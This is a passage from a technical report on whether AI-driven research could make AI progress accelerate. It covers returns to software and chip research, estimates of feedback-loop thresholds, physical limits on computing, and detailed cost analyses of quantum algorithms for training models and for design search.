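| 100 times | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 2.5 times |

The formulas give almost the same results when thinking doubles, but very different results when it increases a hundredfold. In the second case, *r* starts at 3 but falls below 1 once thinking has grown about sixfold. Acceleration would then stop until companies had more equipment. Bloom and colleagues' data can't be used to tell which formula is more realistic, because they combine all spending in one figure.

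Whether hardware research pays back enough probably depends on the kind of chip research. Comparing chip designs in a simulator mainly takes more computing power, which better chips provide, but finding out whether a new material survives manufacturing requires someone to make a sample. AI could help a laboratory learn more with the same equipment by choosing experiments more carefully or replacing some of them with simulations. But these methods would have to keep improving for research effort to grow without new equipment.

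The same problem arises in AI research, where the equipment is chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that a 2025 study tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, but its results were inconclusive. The paper suggests giving teams random amounts of both, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

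Software and hardware may also be complements. As an extreme case, the paper considers a model in which AI's capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is now algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 achieves nothing until developers have more computing power. In such a world, a software boom would soon have to wait for hardware. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs precisely because their supply of chips was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that don't need more chips.

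### A model in which the loops support each other

Research laboratories can also grow if someone pays for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this in an economic model with a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software produces AI that is more useful for designing chips. The model also has an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

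To test this condition, economists build a matrix of how strongly each part of the system speeds up the growth of every other part. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

With only software and chip technology, and no economic loop, the condition is simpler. Forethought notes that the values of *r* for different loops can be added together. If AI does only part of the research in a sector, and its work can replace other inputs as in the first formula above, that sector contributes its *r* multiplied by AI's share of the work:

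*r*(software) × AI's share + *r*(chips) × AI's share > 1

Returns in software are lower than in chips. Forethought reports estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.4 for training image-recognition networks. For AI software as a whole, it cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the true value were 0.8, software research would not sustain acceleration by itself even if AI did all of it. But if AI also did 5% of chip research, where *r* is 5, the sum would be

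0.8 × 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.05

A small contribution in a field with high returns could therefore be enough to take the whole system over the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues report a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite growth by then. Nobody expects infinite growth in reality, so the result is better read as very fast growth until something outside the model stops it. Ord's argument about minimum delays also applies, because chips take time to manufacture however good the research is.

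The 5% is a modest assumption, but full automation of software research is a strong one. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, leading models working on their own could not match a training method that people had recently developed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the returns to research.

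So far there is little evidence of the economic loop outside the AI industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The loop is easier to see within AI companies, whose revenue has grown quickly. But investors fund most of their spending, so for now the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn.

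### How close present AI comes to the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, takes a different approach. It asks whether AI's present contribution to research is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1:

returns to research × increase in research effort from better AI × increase in AI capability from better algorithms

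For the returns to research, the paper compares two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year by one estimate. Research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled each year. The returns are therefore

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Gaining one point takes about 15% more effective compute. With returns of 1, making algorithms 15% better takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each one-point improvement in AI raises research effort by at least 15%, because that is enough to produce the next point.

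The paper then makes a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the whole period, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

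Even 9% may be too high. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate. Making engineers more productive also doesn't increase all research inputs by the same amount, since experiments need chips too.

However, the average doesn't show change over time, and the paper presents evidence that the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared people's research decisions with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the return over those eight would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

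The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, while research inputs triple, the returns to research are ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.6. Each point would then need to add only about 9% to research effort, almost exactly what the paper estimates. A tenfold yearly improvement, the highest estimate it cites, would lower the threshold to 7%. But if research inputs have grown more than threefold a year, as the rapid growth in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests, the threshold would be higher. From these numbers, we can't be confident that AI is below the threshold, only that it isn't clearly above it.

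A loop can also have a large effect without reaching the threshold. At 9% per point instead of 15%, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be. Each improvement then leads to another 0.6 times as large, which leads to one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the original improvement. With steady growth in human researchers and other outside inputs, progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback, but it would then stop accelerating. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed is compatible with such a loop, and also with the early part of a self-sustaining one.

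### Why the two models give different answers

The models don't contradict each other. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, is a co-author of both papers, and the September paper builds on the earlier one. They ask different questions and include different parts of the economy:

| | Davidson and colleagues | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | AI does all of it | AI helps as much as it has since early 2025 |
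| Other research sectors | AI does 5% of the work | Left out of the calculation |
| Extra income from AI | Pays for more research | Left out of the calculation |
| Result | Singularity within six years | Feedback about 60% as strong as necessary |

The most important difference is probably the amount of automation. Davidson and colleagues calculate what would happen after AI had taken over software research, while the September paper estimates how close AI is to sustaining its own progress now. Both results could be correct if acceleration becomes self-sustaining only once AI can do nearly all of the research.

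Leaving out hardware also matters, because returns there have been so high. In the September paper's calculation, the software loop provides about 60% of the strength needed to sustain acceleration. Adding a chip sector with an *r* of 5 would provide the other 40% if each one-point improvement in AI raised the chip industry's research effort by only about 1.2%, or about 20% over the same 16 points.

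Nobody has measured AI's effect on research effort across the chip industry, but 20% seems plausible, since AI already helps with many design tasks. The calculation still overstates hardware's effect in the short run. Better research takes years to produce large numbers of better chips, so the extra feedback would arrive long after the software loop had responded. The paper leaves out the economic loop for the same reason. And if *r* for today's chips were 1.5 rather than 5, each point would have to add about 4%, for a total increase of about 90% over the 16 points.

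Another possible difference is which capabilities AI improves at. The September paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms that a computer can easily test, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI's progress might accelerate in narrow capabilities but remain slow in broad ones. Chip research needs both. A simulator can score a processor layout in hours, but finding out whether a new transistor can be made reliably takes much longer and gives less clear results. If AI's progress is mostly narrow, it could soon be excellent at improving chip designs for existing factories but still contribute little to developing the next manufacturing process.

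### How much room chips have left

The returns to research can't stay high forever, because physics limits how much computing a chip can do with a given amount of energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates how much each of its three feedback loops could still add to effective compute:

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
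|---|---|
| Better chips, with current technology | About 100 times |
| Better chips, close to Landauer's limit | About a million times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 100,000 times |
| Better software | About 10 trillion times, possibly more |

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than this. All these figures are rough, and the software figure is especially hard to check because nobody knows how efficient the best possible algorithm would be. If they are approximately right, chips have higher returns to research than software but much less room for improvement.

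A hundredfold improvement is between six and seven doublings. Chips would use it up in about 13 years at the 1.41-fold yearly growth of recent accelerators. An accelerating loop would use it up in less than five years if *r* stayed at 5, λ was 1, the first doubling took two years and manufacturing caused no delay. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, nearly as many as occurred under Moore's law between 1971 and 2014.

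Acceleration would end before chips reached the limit. If *r* started at 4, Forethought's adjusted estimate, and fell steadily to zero over the hundredfold improvement, it would drop below 1 after about five doublings, when chips were about 32 times as good as today's. Progress would then slow down, although chips could still get about three times better.

That would still be a large gain for AI developers, and the loop could continue if researchers found a successor to current chip technology. But developing new devices and materials and learning to manufacture them takes many physical experiments, and this is the part of chip research where more thinking is least able to replace laboratories and equipment.

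## Whether quantum computers could train neural networks faster

If ordinary chips stop improving, developers might turn to quantum computers, which can solve some huge systems of equations in exponentially fewer steps than the best known ordinary methods. In 2023 researchers worked out how to turn the training of a neural network into such a system. In November 2026 another group estimated the resources that method would need from start to finish. Under their assumptions, a quantum computer would outperform ordinary computers only for models with about 10²¹ parameters, a billion times as many as a trillion-parameter model has, and the calculation would take trillions of years.

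### An algorithm for linear equations

Many of these proposals build on HHL, an algorithm that takes its name from the initials of its inventors. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, consider *N* equations in *N* unknowns:

*Ax* = *b*

The matrix *A* and the list of numbers *b* are known, and the task is to find *x*. An ordinary computer needs at least *N* steps just to write down the answer. HHL avoids this by never writing down *b* or *x* in full:

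1. The quantum computer stores *b* as the amplitudes of a quantum state, which determine how likely each measurement result is. A trillion numbers fit into 40 qubits, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.
2. It lets this state evolve in a way that depends on *A*. This separates *b* into directions that *A* only stretches or shrinks, and records each direction's stretch factor λ in extra qubits.
3. It divides each part of *b* by its λ, which undoes the effect of *A*. If *A* shrinks one direction to a tenth of its length, for instance, that part has to become ten times larger.
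4. The division works only with some probability, so the computer measures one more qubit to find out whether it succeeded. If so, the remaining qubits hold *x*.

The running time is roughly proportional to

log(*N*) × *s*² × *κ*² / *ε*

where *s* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of *A*, *κ* is the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest, and *ε* is the error allowed. For a comparable ordinary method, the time grows in proportion to *N* itself. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, later found a version in which extra precision costs far less.

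Some of this speed-up is probably real. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum calculation can be written as a linear system suited to HHL. An ordinary algorithm that matched HHL's speed on every such system could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which most researchers believe is impossible. But the proof uses artificial systems, so it doesn't cover the ones that come up in machine learning.

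### Four conditions on the speed-up

HHL's output is a quantum state, and a measurement reveals only a little about it. Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, lists four conditions that a user has to meet to keep the exponential speed-up:

1. **Loading.** The computer must be able to prepare *b* quickly. Entering a trillion numbers one at a time takes a trillion steps, so *b* has to come from a simple formula or from quantum random access memory.
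2. **Sparsity.** The matrix must have few nonzero entries in each row, or some other structure that makes the evolution in step 2 fast, and the computer must be able to look those entries up quickly.
3. **Conditioning.** The ratio *κ* must stay small as the system grows.
4. **Readout.** The user must be content with a summary of *x*, such as the position of a very large entry. Learning the value of one particular entry generally takes about *N* runs.

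Aaronson knew of one application that someone had worked out in full, a calculation of how smooth objects scatter electromagnetic waves. A formula gives *A* and *b* from the object's shape, and engineers want only a few numbers from the solution. Even there, the researchers couldn't rule out an ordinary algorithm that would find those numbers about as fast. Training a language model fits the conditions much less well, because the data don't come from a formula and the developer normally wants all the weights.

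The memory could also eliminate the quantum computer's speed advantage. Aaronson points out that if the memory needed a separate processor for every number it stored, those processors could solve the equations about as quickly by working in parallel, without a quantum computer.

### Ordinary algorithms that caught up

An algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash for recommending products used to be one of the most convincing examples of a quantum speed-up in machine learning. It uses a table of how much each customer likes each product, and assumes that customers fall into a small number of types. It seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary algorithm. Ewin Tang tried to prove this, but instead found an ordinary algorithm that does the same task without being exponentially slower.

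In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, Tang (2018) attributes this to how the data are stored. Kerenidis and Prakash had designed a data structure from which a quantum computer can quickly prepare its states. The same structure lets an ordinary computer sample entries at random, picking large entries more often, and a modest number of samples is enough to make a good recommendation. Tang argues that a comparison that assumes fast loading for the quantum algorithm should also allow the ordinary algorithm this kind of sampling. Researchers have since used the idea to "dequantise" several other quantum algorithms, meaning they found ordinary versions that are not exponentially slower.

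These ordinary versions can still be very slow. The running time in Tang's paper grows with roughly the twelfth power of the number of customer types, so twice as many types would take about 4,000 times as long. In *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2023), the time for fitting a linear model grows as *κ*¹¹, whereas the quantum algorithm's time is proportional to *κ*. Kerenidis observes in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) that dequantised algorithms seem slower in practice than standard software that reads the whole matrix. Dequantisation therefore rules out an exponential quantum speed-up for these tasks, but a smaller one is still possible.

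In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) determined how large the remaining gap can be. It depends on a number *ρ*, whose square is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix has a strong effect. A quantum algorithm needs about *ρ* lookups in the matrix, while the best dequantised algorithms need about *ρ*⁴. If *ρ* is 1,000, that is a thousand lookups versus a trillion. The researchers prove that no ordinary algorithm with the same access can do much better in the worst case. GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the central result, and the researchers then worked hard to make the proof understandable.

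A fourth-power speedup is more likely than a quadratic one to remain after the overheads of error correction. But the count leaves out the work of storing the matrix. The hardest matrices in the proof have about *ρ*⁴ entries, so storing one takes about as many steps as the ordinary algorithm needs to read it. A user would gain only by solving many problems with the same stored matrix. That might work for a fixed dataset, but not for a matrix that changes whenever a network's weights change.

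### From gradient descent to one large linear system

Tang's method does not obviously apply to the most direct proposal for training large models, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight − *η* × gradient

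The gradient is the rate at which the network's error rises as the weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. HHL can't perform this step directly, because the gradient depends nonlinearly on all the weights. Liu and colleagues get around this problem in five steps.

First, they approximate the update by a polynomial. For a network with a single weight *u*, it might be

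*u*(next) = 0.9*u* + 0.1*u*²

Second, they treat *u*² as a separate unknown, *v*, which makes the equation linear: *u*(next) = 0.9*u* + 0.1*v*. But *v* now needs an update rule of its own, and squaring the right-hand side of the original equation gives

*v*(next) = 0.81*u*² + 0.18*u*³ + 0.01*u*⁴

This brings in *u*³ and *u*⁴, which need their own rules, and so on without end. The method, called Carleman linearisation, cuts the series off at some power, which introduces a small error.

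Third, they stack these equations for every training step into one linear system, whose solution contains the whole course of training. Fourth, a quantum computer loads the starting weights and solves the system with a variant of HHL. Fifth, repeated measurements recover the final weights.

For a network with *d* weights, the stacked system, cut off at the third power, has *d* + *d*² + *d*³ unknowns per training step. With 1,000 weights and 100 steps, there are about 100 billion unknowns, but their values fit into the amplitudes of 37 qubits. Liu and colleagues prove that the running time grows only as a power of log *d* multiplied by the number of training steps or, under weaker conditions, by the square of that number.

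The proof requires the network to be sparse, meaning that nearly all its weights are zero. Sparsity lets the method work without quantum random access memory. Training must also be dissipative, so that small errors shrink from one step to the next. They shrink if the error surface curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, because nearby training paths then converge. If it curves downwards in some direction, the paths separate and the cut-off error grows.

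Liu and colleagues checked these conditions on ordinary computers. They took an image-recognition network with 7 million parameters, kept the largest 10% of them and trained the network further. Errors tended to shrink at first, but later their estimate of the error grew exponentially. They therefore propose reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them again. Accuracy dropped after each readout and then recovered with more training. For a network with 103 million parameters, they measured only the curvature at the start. This is decent evidence that training can be dissipative early on, at least in small image networks, but it is little help in estimating how long a quantum computer would take.

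The paper also argues that its algorithm is unlikely to be dequantised, because an ordinary algorithm that could solve every dissipative equation of this type could simulate any quantum computer. But the equations that come from neural networks might be among the easier ones. In *Mind the gaps*, Eisert and Preskill (2025) count the proposal, which Eisert co-authored, among the more positive signs for quantum machine learning, though they call the overall potential "largely unknown".

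### What the whole pipeline would cost

Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, put times on each part of Liu's method. They consider 100 training steps and assume at first that only 100 weights are nonzero, however large the network is. They then look for the crossover point in three comparisons, each of which includes more of the work:

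| Quantum work included | Ordinary competitor | Parameters at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear system once | Solving the same linear system | About 1,000 | About 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Also loading the weights and reading them out | Solving the same linear system | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| Also computing the gradients | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

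The top row reflects a real advantage of the quantum solver, whose time grows only with log *d*, while the ordinary solver's grows with *d*³. But nobody would train a network by solving the linear system on an ordinary computer. By the paper's formula, gradient descent on the same ordinary machine would train the 1,000-parameter network in about three minutes and the million-parameter network in about two days.

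Readout explains the jump from 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ seconds. Every measurement destroys the solution, so the quantum computer has to solve the whole system again for the next one. Recovering *r* weights with an error of *ε* takes about

*r*³ / *ε*²

runs, which for 100 weights and an error of 0.01 is ten billion.

The number of nonzero weights therefore matters more than the size of the network. More nonzero weights also make the matrix denser, which adds a factor of *r*² to each run, so the total time grows with *r*⁵. Doubling the number of nonzero weights multiplies the time by 32. The quantum computer keeps its advantage over the ordinary solver as networks grow only if *r* grows more slowly than the fifth root of *d*, which is about 250 when *d* is a trillion. When Wolf and colleagues let 10% of the weights be nonzero and included readout, the quantum computer was not faster at any size. Liu and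 colleagues kept the same share in their own experiment, which came to 700,000 weights.

### Why computing the gradients removes the advantage

The quantum computer needs the equations before it can start, and their coefficients come from the gradients of the network's error. For a typical network, an ordinary computer has to calculate a gradient for every parameter. This takes time proportional to *d*, as ordinary training does, so the quantum method's total time can't grow only with log *d*.

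The remaining speedup is a constant factor. Gradient descent calculates the gradients at each of the 100 steps, while the quantum method calculates them once and uses the result to cover all 100 steps. Even an infinitely fast quantum computer would therefore make training at most about 100 times as fast. Covering more steps at once would raise this limit, but Wolf estimates that the solver's time grows with the square of the number of steps, and the linearised equations would have to stay accurate for longer.

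Some networks might avoid the problem. If symmetries or shared parameters allowed a short formula to describe all the coefficients, the quantum computer could generate them as needed. Wolf and colleagues know of no such formula for networks in general.

### Which assumptions favour which side

The crossover at 10²¹ parameters is very uncertain, but most of the paper's simplifications make the quantum computer look better than it would be:

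| Assumption | Side it favours | More realistic alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary computer performs 10⁹ operations a second | Quantum | One accelerator performs about a million times as many |
| A logical operation takes 10 nanoseconds | Quantum | About 25 microseconds in a large surface code, 2,500 times as long |
| Looking up a matrix entry costs a single expensive operation | Quantum | Probably many operations |
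| Failed runs and unusable measurements take no time | Quantum | The computer has to repeat them |
| Training is always dissipative | Quantum | True only for part of training |
| The quantum solver's time grows with *κ*²/*ε*² | Ordinary | Liu's solver needs only about *κ* × log(1/*ε*) |
| Moving data in an ordinary computer takes no time | Ordinary | It often takes longer than the arithmetic |

Wolf and colleagues chose the slower solver because it is the only one with a published estimate for an error-corrected machine. In their example *κ* is about 200 and *ε* is 0.01, so Liu's solver would be roughly 400,000 times as fast as the one they chose if the constant factors were similar. That would lower the crossover to a few quadrillion parameters and several million years. Replacing the slow ordinary computer with a single accelerator would then raise the crossover's parameter count about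 a millionfold.

According to the paper, its times are for calculations done one after another, and parallel computing could shorten them drastically. Developers trained one version of the language model LLaMA in 21 days by splitting about a million GPU-hours of work across 2,048 GPUs. Nobody has yet shown that quantum computers can split up the work of solving a linear system in a similar way.

Speeding up only the ordinary computers wouldn't bring the crossover any closer, though. The quantum calculation would still take as long, and in that time the faster ordinary computers could train an even larger model. One easy way to speed up the quantum calculation is to do the ten billion readout runs in parallel, since they don't depend on one another. But even with a separate quantum computer for each run, the calculation at the final crossover point would take around 300 years.

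The result applies to one method of training, and a better way to read out the weights or describe the gradients could change it a great deal. The new approach would have to improve several parts of the method at once, because a faster solver wouldn't speed up the gradient calculation, and reading out the weights would still be a problem even if calculating the gradients took no time.

### A proven advantage in memory

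The strongest result in favour of quantum machine learning concerns memory. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) prove that a small quantum computer can perform some tasks on ordinary data that would require exponentially more memory on any ordinary computer. The tasks are solving linear systems, sorting items into two classes, and finding the main pattern of variation in a dataset.

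Quantum oracle sketching is a method that works without quantum random access memory. The quantum computer receives one random piece of data at a time, performs a small operation that depends on it, and then discards the data. Together, these operations approximate what a quantum memory holding the entire dataset would do. The method needs a large number of samples, which grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm queries the data.

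For a dataset of size *N*, the number of qubits the quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log *N*. An ordinary computer with memory proportional to *N*⁰·⁹⁹ can't do the same task, even with unlimited time. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. If the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays the same, an ordinary computer with too little memory also needs vastly more samples.

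In simulations with film reviews and with gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough for tasks where ordinary methods had to store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers, depending on the method. But even 60 million numbers take up only about half a gigabyte, which any laptop can hold. The saving would matter more for far larger datasets, or for streams of data that are impractical to store.

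The result reduces the memory needed for data, which isn't the main constraint on training large models. Developers can already store their training data but lack fast computation. The quantum computer still has to process about *N* samples, so it gains no exponential advantage in time over an ordinary computer with enough memory. At just one 25-microsecond operation per sample, a trillion samples would take more than nine months. The tasks with a proven advantage are also much simpler than training a deep network, since the classifier only separates two groups with a flat boundary.

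### Advantages in generating data and in learning from quantum states

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, used a 68-qubit processor to run models that generate strings of bits. They designed the models so that an ordinary computer can train them efficiently but can't efficiently generate their outputs. A quantum computer would therefore help with running a trained model but wouldn't speed up its training. AI developers would benefit only if the patterns these models generate proved useful, and so far the researchers have chosen patterns because they are hard to generate.

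Quantum computers may also be better at learning from data that are themselves quantum states. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) simulates a task in which a learner receives such states and predicts the result of a particular measurement. One learner used a quantum circuit to process each state before measuring it. The other measured every state in a fixed way and processed the results on an ordinary computer. With 30 to 40 qubits and realistic noise, the second learner would need months or years of measurements to match the first.

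This advantage could appear on machines close to today's, without full error correction. But the researchers describe the task as contrived, and they simulated the hardware. The result doesn't directly apply to training language models, because they learn from text, which nobody has to measure. It is more relevant to AI that learns from quantum sensors or from simulations of molecules.

### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

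The training methods described so far use a quantum computer to find the weights of an ordinary network. Researchers have also tried replacing the network itself with a quantum neural network, which is a quantum circuit with adjustable operations whose settings play the role of weights. The quantum computer loads one example, applies the operations and measures some of the qubits to get an answer. An ordinary computer then adjusts the settings to improve the answer. This approach avoids the worst of the loading problem because the quantum computer loads only one example at a time.

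Calculating the gradients is much harder in a quantum neural network than in an ordinary one. An ordinary computer gets the gradients for all the weights in about twice the time it takes to run the network once. The standard quantum method has to run the circuit at two different settings for every weight, so a network with a million weights needs two million settings per training step. The circuit has to run many times at each setting because measurement results are random.

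The gradients may also be too small to measure. In many circuits, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, according to *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers call this a barren plateau because the error surface becomes almost flat, which makes it hard to tell how to adjust the circuit to reduce the error. If the variance halved with each added qubit, a typical gradient in a 50-qubit circuit would be about 0.00000003. Distinguishing it from random measurement noise would take around 10¹⁵ runs, or more than 30 years at a microsecond each.

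Researchers have found quantum circuits without barren plateaus, but *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) argues that many of these circuits don't need a quantum computer. Barren plateaus arise because the possible states of *n* qubits form a space with 2ⁿ dimensions, in which the useful signal gets lost. The usual remedies keep the calculation in a much smaller part of that space, which an ordinary computer can often handle, although it may first need some data from a quantum device.

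Quantum convolutional networks, for example, which borrow their layout from image-recognition networks, avoid barren plateaus under certain conditions, and *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes how an ordinary computer can simulate them if it can describe their input. Kerenidis adds that they had done well in earlier tests because the test data were easy in a way that suited them.

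Cerezo and colleagues collected cases but didn't prove a general rule, and there are possible exceptions. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) describes a circuit whose gradients shrink only moderately fast, even though its state spreads over parts of the space that are mostly enormous. The paper concludes that the absence of a barren plateau doesn't by itself make a circuit easy to simulate, but it doesn't claim a quantum advantage.

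Kerenidis proposes circuits meant to be both trainable and hard to simulate. They contain *k* particles spread over *n* qubits, and the variance of the gradient is proportional to *k*³/*n*⁵. With the best known method, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate the output grows exponentially with *k*. With 100 particles, one query takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or around a second of work for an accelerator. With 120, one of the world's largest supercomputers couldn't process one query a second. The design also reduces the number of different circuits needed for each training step by a factor of *n*/*k*, from 4 million to 400,000 with 1,000 qubits and 100 particles.

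If these results hold up, quantum neural networks can be trainable and still have a quantum advantage, which would remove one of the main theoretical objections to them. Training would still be slow. With 1,000 qubits and 100 particles, a typical gradient would be roughly 0.00003, so each circuit would probably have to run millions of times. Kerenidis, who works at both a quantum computing company and a university, says that only large tests on real data can settle whether the functions these circuits compute are useful. The tests so far have been small, and in a large benchmark study cited by *Quantum Graph Neural Networks*, simple ordinary models often did better than the quantum ones.

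## Whether quantum optimisation could help design models and chips

A quantum computer might also help AI by searching for better training settings, network structures or chip layouts, without training any network itself. Quantum search takes far fewer steps than ordinary search, but each step is so slow that a quantum computer would take longer than an ordinary one on most design problems.

### Grover search

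Lov Grover's algorithm from 1996 looks for one good candidate among *N* when the only thing anyone can do is test candidates. An ordinary computer has to test about half of them on average. Grover search works as follows:

1. The quantum computer puts its qubits into an equal combination of all the candidates, each with an amplitude of 1/√*N*.
2. It runs the test on this combination, which flips the sign of the good candidate's amplitude.
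3. It reflects every amplitude about the average. This raises the good candidate's amplitude to about 3/√*N* and barely changes the others.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about 0.79 × √*N* times, then measures the qubits and almost certainly finds the good candidate.

With a million candidates, Grover search takes about 785 rounds. Researchers have proved that it works for any test a computer can run, and that no quantum algorithm can do much better without using some structure in the problem. A related algorithm finds the candidate with the best score. Experiments are still tiny. One in *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) searched eight items with three logical qubits.

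Whether fewer rounds save time depends on how long each test takes. Suppose that a quantum computer tests a candidate in a millisecond and an ordinary processor does so in a microsecond. Leaving out the factor of 0.79, they take equally long when

√*N* × 10⁻³ seconds = *N* × 10⁻⁶ seconds

The crossover point is therefore a million candidates, which take either machine one second. But an ordinary search is easy to divide among many processors. Against a million processors, the crossover point rises to 10¹⁸ candidates, and the search takes about 12 days. Adding quantum computers helps much less, since 100 of them, each searching a hundredth of the candidates, are only ten times as fast as one.

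### How error correction uses up the gain

Real quantum computers would probably be much slower than this example assumes. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, calculated crossover times for superconducting qubits protected by the surface code. If a test takes *t*(quantum) on a quantum computer and *t*(ordinary) on one of *P* ordinary processors, a quadratic speedup pays off only for searches that take longer than

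*P* × *t*(quantum)² / *t*(ordinary)

Because the quantum time is squared, a test that takes ten times as long on the quantum computer raises the crossover time a hundredfold. The researchers, who work at Google, estimated that one basic logic gate would take 170 microseconds with error correction, whereas an ordinary circuit needs less than a nanosecond. They considered a minimal test with only 100 such gates, and a more realistic case, one step of simulated annealing on a problem with 512 variables:

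| Quantum speedup | Ordinary processors | Crossover time, minimal test | Crossover time, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1 million | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1 million | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

A quartic speedup cuts the number of steps to roughly its fourth root, while a quadratic one cuts it only to roughly its square root. With a quadratic speedup, even a quantum computer with gates 100 times as fast would have to run for 32 days before it overtook 1,000 ordinary processors at simulated annealing. Babbush and colleagues also note that a quantum computer would probably need thousands of ordinary processors just to decode its errors. If 3,000 of those processors did the search themselves, the quantum computer would need about a year to overtake them, even on the minimal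 test.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, estimated how complicated a test could be if the quantum computer had to outperform a classical chip within about two weeks. They compared a hypothetical future machine with 10,000 logical qubits to a single custom chip with as many transistors as NVIDIA's A100. With a quadratic speedup, the test could contain at most 68 simple logic operations, fewer than one 16-bit multiplication needs. A cubic speedup would allow about 46,000 multiplications, and a quartic one 2.8 million. Even the quick estimate of wire length that chip placers use takes several additions and comparisons for each connection, and a block has many thousands of connections.

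These calculations make many assumptions that favour the quantum computer, and later work has mostly confirmed their results. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites two further studies that found quadratic speedups impractical, one for search in general and one for a problem in cryptography. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), Babbush, King and colleagues still think that a practical advantage within the next two decades will probably need more than a quadratic speedup. Eisert and Preskill expect Grover search to become valuable only after many decades, if at all.

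### Testing a network means training it

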